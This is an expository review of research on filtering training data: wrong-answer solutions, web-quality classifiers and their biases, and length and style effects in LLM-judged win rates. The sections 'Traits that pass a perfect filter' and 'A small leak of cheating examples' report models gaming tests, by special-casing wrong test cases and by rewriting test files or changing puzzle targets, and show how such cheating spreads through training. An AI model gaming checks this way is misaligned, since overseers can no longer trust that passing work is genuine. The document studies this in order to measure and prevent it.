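The filter's second kind of error matters only if the discarded solutions were worth keeping. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they were in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of the 48,000 solutions, 22,222 had the right answer and 25,778 had the wrong one. They then fine-tuned one copy of each student model only on the solutions with right answers, and another copy only on those with wrong answers, which the filter would discard.

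| Average score on five mathematics benchmarks | Untrained | Right-answer solutions | Wrong-answer solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these runs and a second set with a different training loss, the students trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the other students' accuracy and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models. Results were similar with a teacher from another model family, Gemma3-12B, and with science questions instead of mathematics.

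The students evidently didn't learn the wrong answers. When Yu, Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the problems it had trained on, its accuracy had risen by 21.5 points after training on wrong answers and by 23.3 points after training on right ones. They think students mainly learn to break a problem into parts and carry a derivation through to the end. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning larger Qwen models only on problems they could already solve helped about as much as using a random selection, which fits that explanation.

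Many of the wrong solutions were also nearly right. In one, the model multiplies 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. It correctly uses the fact that almost everything cancels, but starts counting from 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A student could still learn the method from this solution. Yu, Liang and colleagues accept that their conclusion applies to local mistakes by a competent teacher, not to reasoning that has broken down completely.

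Two other features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. The wrong-answer set was 16% larger and probably contained more solutions to hard problems, since problems that the teacher always solves produce no wrong answers. Three of the four students in the table were base models with very low starting scores. As in the self-play experiments, some of their gain may have come from learning to give answers in a usable form, which students can learn from wrong solutions as well as from right ones. Llama, the student that already followed instructions, lost the most from training on wrong answers: 2.5 points with the standard loss, though only 0.6 with the other loss.

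Keeping wrong solutions could help when removing them would leave less data. Adding five times as many wrong solutions to a set of 512 right-answer ones raised the smallest Qwen model's average from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer solutions grew.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage for unfiltered data in *Hint Tuning*, but the evidence is much weaker. They trained one version of a model on all 1,000 of its collected solutions and another on only the 421 with correct answers. The unfiltered version scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% for the filtered version, and 53.3% compared with 33.3% on another competition, HMMT 2025.

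The filtered set was less than half the size of the unfiltered one, and Fan and colleagues didn't train a model on 421 randomly chosen solutions, so the difference in scores could be due to quantity alone. Each test also has only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems on AIME 2025 and six on HMMT. In their main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model trained on the unfiltered set scored 59.4% on AIME 2025 and 32.7% on HMMT. The 20-point gap on HMMT may therefore be mostly noise. Before any of this training, which was meant to shorten its solutions, the model had scored 73.3% on AIME 2025.

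Fan and colleagues identify a plausible way for the filter to cause harm. The filter mostly removed long, exploratory solutions to hard problems. The standard deviation of solution length was about 36,000 tokens in the full set and about 8,000 in the filtered one. Filtering by correct answers also selects for easy problems and short solutions, unless there are enough attempts at each hard problem to find one that works.

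The effect of filtering may depend on the size of the student model. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes a series of public training sets for reasoning models, reports that checking answers may have hurt a 7-billion-parameter model and helped a 32-billion one. The third dataset in the series was built without checking answers. *ReNIO* (2026) found that training only on incorrect attempts beat training only on correct ones, and led the student to check and revise its work more. However, that result comes from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempts and a teacher model supplies better probabilities for each token. The student therefore learns from corrections to its mistakes, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it would imitate them.

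### Traits that pass a perfect filter

Filtering training data by outcome can let through a trait that appears only in the reasoning, even when every outcome is classified correctly. In 2025, researchers tested this with short programming problems. Each prompt included some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by special-casing, or recognising the input from the wrong test and returning the incorrect value listed for it. The researchers counted this as a hack.

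1. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and removed any hacks that were left. An LLM judge did the sorting. One of the researchers then read through much of the final set of 146 examples and took out two or three hacks that the judge had missed.
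3. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest responses, including the reasoning before each program.
4. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on honest responses with the instruction left in place.

On new problems of the same kind, the control hacked less often than the untrained model. The model from step 3 hacked significantly more often, although every program in its training data was honest.

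The reasoning in those examples is the likely explanation. According to an LLM judge, 50% of the responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one response, the model considers adding a workaround for the incorrect tests, then decides to write the correct logic first. Training on such passages with the instruction deleted teaches the model to think about passing tests without being asked. But when the researchers read ten randomly chosen examples, they judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

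The instruction, not the filter, made this trait common in the pool of candidates. By the covariance identity, a filter based only on the programs could remove the trait only to the extent that it was correlated with hacking.

Through subliminal learning, a model can also pick up traits from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text shows no sign of them. To test whether this fully explained the hacking, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. In every case, the models trained without the instruction hacked more than those trained with it, so subliminal learning can't be the full explanation. The results also suggest that honest examples of this kind raise hacking only in a model that seldom hacks to begin with.

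Some commenters objected that the filter may have removed the problems where models naturally hack, leaving those where models talk about hacking but don't do it. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could usually find an honest response even where hacking was common. Commenters also questioned the most dramatic comparison, in which training on honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. The model trained on hacks had the instruction to hack in its training prompts, so it could have learned to hack only when told to, which makes it a poor benchmark for how much hacking training can cause.

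Others found the result unsurprising, because developers already use this technique deliberately. They generate responses with a special prompt, remove the prompt and train on the responses, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were always there. Several people asked for a version trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If the extra hacking disappeared, that would show the reasoning was responsible. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable but hadn't run it.

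The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today, and they confirmed it only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it. Deleting the instruction is unusual, but developers do sometimes generate training data with prompts that they later remove. They couldn't tell from an outcome filter what else the prompt had put into the reasoning.

### A small leak of cheating examples

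Filters rarely catch every bad example, and *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a few missed ones can do. The task is a number puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file with the test that checks it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they always know which passes are genuine.

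Researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, although nobody had asked it to, and about 1.2% of the kept solutions (roughly 190) were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned several models on this data, then trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly for passing the test.

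After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated, so a developer who tested them at that point would have seen little cause for concern. During reinforcement learning, cheating rose sharply within about 100 steps in the most susceptible models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts. It cheated by rewriting the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat without seeing any examples always changed the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models learned a particular method from the examples, as well as a general tendency to cheat.

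The best evidence that the leak was responsible is a matched comparison. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles without cheating, more than with any other remedy they tried.

The effect varied a lot between models. Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after training on the contaminated data. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat by themselves, so clean data isn't always enough to prevent cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating started later with 5% than with the higher proportions. In one model, the cheating rate reached about 80% whatever the proportion. In another, it levelled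 off at 19% with 5% cheats and at around 50% with 10% or 20%.

Repeated filtering could amplify a leak in the same way, even without reinforcement learning. Suppose cheating solutions always pass the test and honest attempts pass half the time. Each round of rejection fine-tuning then doubles the odds of cheating, provided the model reproduces the mix of solutions it was trained on. Starting from 1.2%, cheating would reach 61% after seven rounds. The same arithmetic favours sound reasoning when α is greater than β, but here the bad solutions are more likely to pass.

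The cheating also carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of the test cases and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% at the end of training. The models cheated in a new way, by copying expected values from the visible tests into their programs. GPT-5-nano was used to classify programs as cheating, and its agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to substantial, so these rates are less certain than those for the puzzle.

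### Scoring well and reasoning soundly

The results on wrong-answer solutions suggest that the filter is hardly needed, while those on false positives suggest that it isn't strict enough. Both can be true because the first concern final answers and the second concern reasoning. Yu, Liang and colleagues scored their students only on final answers, and showed that a student can score well after learning from solutions that end in mistakes. This left open whether its reasoning was as sound as that of a student trained on right answers. Mang and colleagues checked the reasoning, and found that a model trained for right answers often reached them by unsound steps. Running their judge on solutions from Yu, Liang and colleagues' two sets of students, those trained on right answers and those trained on wrong ones, would show whether the filter improves soundness even where it does little for scores.

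Studies of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers have measured both the answers and the reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained this way. Given enough attempts per problem, the base model caught up when only final answers counted. When a judge model also had to approve the reasoning, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. Rewarding answers therefore improved the reasoning too, as their theorem predicts, but flaws remained. In their own training run, the model eventually answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, while a substantial fraction of its solutions to them were still flawed. A developer who checked only the answers would have thought the model had nothing left to learn from those questions.

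Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found less reason for optimism on a wider range of tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for right answers, then measured whether its answers depended on its reasoning and whether the reasoning was complete enough for somebody else to follow. To test dependence, they cut the reasoning short at each point, made the model answer immediately and recorded how much the probability of its final answer changed. To test completeness, they checked whether another model reading the reasoning gave the same answer with and without seeing the question. Training generally raised accuracy, but dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and completeness on 17.

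On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little to accuracy. Unneeded reasoning isn't necessarily unsound, but it matters to anyone who hopes to check a model's work by reading it. First fine-tuning the model on a few high-quality solutions improved both measures, as did adding the two measures to the reward. With the added measures, accuracy was as high as when the reward was for answers alone.

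For some tasks the reasoning is the product, so judging the product means judging the reasoning. A mathematical proof, for example, has no final answer to compare with a reference. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) calls the final answer an "unreliable proxy" for correct reasoning, and describes training a verifier to read whole proofs and using its judgements to train the model that writes them. As the proofs become harder to check, the verifier needs further training, so the developers use extra computing power to label difficult new proofs and add them to its training data.

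## Audits of classifiers that select web text

Most web pages have no answer for a correct-answer filter to check, so developers choosing pretraining text rely on scores from a quality classifier. *Apertus* (2025), for example, describes an open language model whose developers took much of its English web text from datasets that such classifiers had selected.

### How developers build a quality classifier

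1. Developers define good text by example. One way is to collect reference texts. For GPT-3, OpenAI used books, Wikipedia and pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The other way is to have a language model grade a sample of pages. For the dataset FineWeb-Edu, Llama-3-70B graded about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching schoolchildren.
2. They train a small classifier on the examples. With reference texts, it learns to tell them apart from random web pages. With grades, it learns to predict the grade.
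3. They score every page in the collection.
4. They keep the pages above a cutoff, often the top 10% or a grade of at least 3. OpenAI instead sampled pages at random, with better odds for higher scores.

The classifier has to be small because the collections are huge. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) counts 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has about 110 million parameters and can process only 512 tokens at a time. It is trained to imitate a language model's grades, which themselves stand in for human judgement. The imitation is rough, since *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports a macro F1 score of 0.50, where 1 would mean that the classifier reproduced every grade.

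Many languages have too little good text to supply examples for training a quality classifier. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) therefore translated about 5 million web pages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original pages.

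### Higher benchmark scores without closer resemblance

Developers often assume that the reference texts would be ideal training data if there were enough of them, and that the classifier finds more text like them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, using five sets of reference texts. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with varying strictness, then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, and how well it predicted the reference texts.

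With four of the five sets of reference texts, accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter. With the fifth, a set of mathematical web pages, very strict filtering lowered it. But the models got steadily better at predicting the reference texts only when those texts were the ARC-Easy questions themselves. With the other four sets, prediction improved at first and then got worse, and with two of those, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the reference texts than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

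This happens because the classifier learns what separates the reference set from the web. A page's score therefore depends on how common that kind of page is in the reference set divided by how common it is on the web.

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prose | 30% | 69% | 0.4 |
| News articles | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Worked explanations | 10% | 1% | 10 |

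A filter that keeps the top 1% of the web keeps only worked explanations, which make up a tenth of the reference set. A model that uses this filtered text is trained on nothing like the rest of the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They used the classifier to sort one reference set into ten groups by score. As filtering got stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning a larger model on that group raised the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, while fine-tuning on the whole reference set did not.

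They also compared the classifier with a method designed to reproduce the mix of the reference set. With OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by GPT models, as the reference set, that method gave better predictions of the reference texts but lower benchmark accuracy than the classifier did.

In another experiment, a model trained on filtered text was more accurate than one trained on the filter's reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues first selected the 20% of web text that scored highest for resemblance to OpenOrca, which gave them a reference set large enough to train on. They then built a second classifier with that set as its reference and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set. A classifier had chosen both sets from web text, so the result shows that a strict second filter can select better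 training data than a loose first one, but not that filtered web text is better than carefully edited text such as textbooks.

According to the paper, filtering works mainly by removing bad text. The kept pages were unlike the discarded ones, but they weren't especially like the reference set. Yet accuracy mostly kept rising under stricter filters, and the kept pages moved closer to the benchmark questions. I would expect removing bad text to stop helping once that text was gone, so a match in subject matter probably accounts for some of the gain.

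Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test, which they call data-conditioning, of whether a score measures quality in a general sense. One dataset is better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. This could never happen with perfect training, but it happens in practice because some text is easier to learn from.

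They first tried the test on text whose quality they controlled by shuffling the words in a varying share of documents. Training on less shuffled text mostly helped models predict more shuffled text, though completely unshuffled text was an exception. The classifier's scores did not follow this pattern. When web text was split into bands by score, models trained on middle-scoring bands predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% did.

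This is a demanding test, because text can be good for learning science without helping a model predict advertisements. If a classifier fails it, a higher score doesn't mean the text is better for every purpose. That isn't a problem for a developer who only wants higher benchmark accuracy.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

A classifier can pick up any feature that separates its examples from the rest of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues trained a classifier on OpenOrca's texts, which are shorter than typical web pages, and it gave short pages higher scores. Choosing different OpenOrca texts didn't remove this preference, but comparing the texts with web pages of similar length did.

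Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how style affects classifiers' scores. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. Three classifiers then scored both versions of each page.

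| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten pages newly admitted at a cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | about 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the FineWeb-Edu figure as about 7%. That classifier had the smallest average rise, but at the stricter cutoff of 4 it admitted about 1% of rewritten pages, the largest share of any classifier tested.

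One of the pages was a review of a chocolate and rose tea. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76 when "one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had" became a section on the "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea". The score of a lesson plan about binary code, already 4.17, barely changed. In a separate sample, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

Some of the rise is intended. The grading instructions for FineWeb-Edu reward coherent text and a clear, consistent writing style, so a tidier page should earn a somewhat higher grade. But the rewrite did not make the tea review more useful to a school. The experiment also did not test a rewrite in another style, such as a newspaper's, so the classifiers may respond to any clean-up by a language model rather than to Wikipedia's style in particular.

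Llama 3.1 70B's grades may be too generous. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students grade 100 pages by the same instructions, with three students per page, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. These were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

No one trained a model on the rewritten pages, so the effect on a finished model is unknown. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a real page's style is better or worse than its substance, which is what matters for ordinary filtering. It is more direct evidence about manipulation, because it shows that a website owner could get poor content past the filter with one automatic rewrite.

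In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity across languages. They trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French, and a model trained on the pages it chose had higher average accuracy than one trained on the French classifier's choices. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether the classifier learned something general about informative writing or recognised formatting that the example texts share in every language.

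### Whose writing the filters remove

People from different places and backgrounds write differently, so a filter that responds to style and subject can also favor some groups of writers. Gururangan, Card and colleagues made the first detailed study of this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

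Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the average score, and a move from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one was associated with a rise of about 7 points. Together, all the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

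Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, whereas the OpenOrca classifier gave shorter pages higher scores.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources had about the same distribution of scores, so the filter would have been little help to a developer who wanted factual accuracy. Among 12,100 English-language exam essays, the scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the scores far better than the marks did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

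*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. When each filter discarded the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, the rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. When each kept only the top 10%, the same filter retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. The occupations favoured varied with the reference text. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit retained 43% of game developers' pages, while one trained on Wikipedia favoured sopranos, conductors and composers.

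The filters did not consistently favour the powerful. Pages from less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but a country's scores had no significant link to its economic output. Nearly all the filters also favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, even within the same subject, partly because organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

Filters that check whether a page is in English showed the clearest regional effect. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were bilingual, and others were in English but full of names that the filter misidentified as another language. An audit of the quality classifier alone would miss these losses.

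Region is also hard to audit at scale. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to use web addresses to assign every document in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 to a region, and succeeded for only 26%.

The main evidence on dialect comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. The paper tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their reference texts, so a formal reference set doesn't always produce this bias. Software identified African American Language in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a roughly thirtyfold drop.

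However, the software that found these texts was unreliable. When native speakers checked a sample from another web dataset, they saw features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with the software's lowest confidence scores and in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter ought to remove. The test of the 16 filters used texts from the highest confidence range. These were also about a third shorter on average than the comparison texts, and many filters give short texts lower scores. The direction of the bias is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

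A filter can discard a large share of dialect text and still work as intended. FineWeb-Edu's developers wanted teaching material, and everyday conversation doesn't qualify in any dialect. A developer building an assistant for the general public needs a model that understands how its users write, so the same filter would remove useful data. Keeping more dialect text would not be enough, though, because annotators judged that about a quarter of the dialect texts that passed one word-based filter reinforced stereotypes.

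### Benchmark performance as the target

Quality classifiers raise benchmark scores for a fixed amount of training. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens of web text, chosen either by a filter or at random, a control that many studies of selection lack. The filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common tasks. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* reports gains in Arabic from two kinds of classifier.

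The choice of classifier still matters. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that, for German, filtering with a classifier trained on textbook-like examples, like FineWeb-Edu's, gave no gain over unfiltered text, but filtering with one trained on instructions and answers did.

An average can also hide where the gain comes from. Sabolčec and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in 21 languages, with and without their multilingual version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier selecting the text.

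| Benchmark | No quality classifier | Educational classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 38.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| ARC, translated | 25.9% | 29.4% |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| XNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 40.9% | 41.2% |
| Average of all nine benchmarks | 38.5% | 41.4% |

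The three science benchmarks account for about three quarters of the average gain. A classifier that selects school teaching material helped most with school science questions, as it should. A developer who cared mainly about everyday situations would have gained almost nothing.

The higher INCLUDE score is some evidence that filtering didn't reduce the model's regional knowledge, since INCLUDE is independent of this classifier. The FineWeb2-HQ classifier also raised the score, but INCLUDE isn't an independent measure in that case, because Turki and colleagues list INCLUDE questions among the examples of good text that the classifier learned from.

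The evidence on cultural knowledge is thinner. Models with 8 billion parameters scored 59.3% on CulturalBench when their data was selected with a version of the educational classifier trained only on English, and 61.6% with the version trained on many languages. Sabolčec and colleagues don't report a CulturalBench score for a model that had the same final training without a quality classifier, so the comparison can't show whether filtering itself helped or harmed. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks are also unlikely to contain African American Language. A developer who chose filters by benchmark score wouldn't notice if the model became worse at understanding it.

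Whether filtering helps also depends on how much computing power is available relative to text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions of the sample. They trained models of various sizes for as long as the data kept helping, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text. The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little training, but it eventually became the best for models with at least 330 million parameters. This held even for predicting FineWeb-Edu, which a quality classifier had selected.

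Quantity probably explains much of this. The strictest filter left 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same text many times. Nait Saada and colleagues always kept enough text to avoid repetition, so the two results are compatible. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small filtered set of German text beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one. That needn't conflict with Mohri and colleagues' result either, because the amount of training unfiltered text needed to overtake filtered text grew quickly with the size of the sample. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook one of the filtered versions after about one pass over 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes over 10 billion.

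Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would give better results than training on a filtered version once the training run reaches around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection of 240 trillion, and the filter uses simple rules rather than a quality classifier. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limit.

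## Judged win rates of chat assistants

Many requests to chat assistants, such as for a draft letter or advice about a job, have no reference answer. For these requests, developers can use judged win rates, in which a paid rater, a user or an LLM judge chooses between two answers.

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in 2023 and 2024, uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. For each of 805 instructions, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes.

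Models on Arena face different opponents, so their plain win rates aren't comparable. Arena instead fits a rating R for each model, so that the chance of model A beating model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

Developers use these judgements to choose training data, either directly or through a reward model. They also use them to compare several finished versions of an assistant and release the one that wins most often. Choosing a model this way can bring in correlated traits, just as choosing training examples can.

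### Training on the longest answers

The best-known correlated trait is length. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, selected training data by length alone. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with model-written responses. They compared this model with others trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 responses that GPT-3.5 scored highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had picked or written by hand.

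With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the longest responses beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. It also beat the other two models, although most of its training examples had received a mediocre score of 3.5 out of 5 from GPT-3.5.

The judge might have favoured long answers, and Zhao and colleagues tested for this in several ways. In one test, they blocked the rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The rivals still lost, but this is weak evidence because a model that can't stop will probably ramble. A better test used prompts to make the answers similar in length. The model trained on the longest responses still won, with answers averaging 184 tokens against 197 for the model trained on all of Alpaca. People told to ignore length also preferred it to that model in 71% of 425 judgements.

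Length therefore seems to have tracked something useful in Alpaca, where many responses are very short. But the judged win rate did not track scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, where the LIMA model scored 55.9%, the base model 53.1%, and the model trained on the longest responses only about 1 point more than the base model. A developer who chose between the two trained models by GPT-4's verdicts would have picked the one that did worse on these tests. A model trained on the same 1,000 long responses after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them in a better style did well on both measures, scoring 56.4% on the benchmarks and beating the LIMA model in judged comparisons.

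### Taking length out of the win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change a score. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to answer either as concisely or with as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the log-odds of winning are the sum of three terms:

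- a model term, for how good the model is compared with the baseline
- a length term, which grows with the difference in length but levels off when the difference is large
- an instruction term, because the baseline is better at some instructions than at others

The corrected win rate leaves out the length term. Suppose that, for some model, the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, and the length term adds 0.8 because its answers are long. The judge will prefer its answers about 60% of the time, but its corrected win rate will be about 40%.

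The correction changed the leaderboard a lot. Before it, a fine-tuned Mistral model that used best-of-16 won 34.9% of comparisons, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 15.8%, with answers less than half as long. After it, both had win rates of about 30%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

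For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction narrowed the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6%. It worked less well for some other models, such as Claude 2.1, whose win rate ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction and from 18.2% to 30.3% after it. Some of the remaining gap may be real, since an instruction to be concise can make an answer less useful.

The method also assumes that developers want to compare answers as if they had the same length, which isn't always true. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis which argued that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. If so, removing the effect of length removes some credit for useful information as well as for padding.

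### Style and knowledge

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested what an LLM judge penalises. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and made the same kind of change to every answer from one model.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the judged score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
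| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have missed many of the wrong facts, so the small penalty doesn't show that it gives little weight to the errors it detects. This matters little for data selection, because the false answers would pass either way.

Feuer and colleagues also compared judged scores with benchmarks that have definite answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They measured 8-billion-parameter models before and after training on preferred and rejected answers.

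| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Preference training raised every judged score and slightly lowered every knowledge score. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. The differences between rows matter more for choosing a model. After preference training, the Magpie model's judged score was more than three times the Tulu model's, but it did worse on all three other measures.

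*Style Outweighs Substance* overstates its findings when it says in its abstract that judges' preferences don't correlate with these qualities. Among eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard-Auto had correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of ordinary benchmarks, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for Arena's human votes. With only eight models these figures are rough, but they suggest that judges' preferences are a proxy for these qualities, though a weak one.

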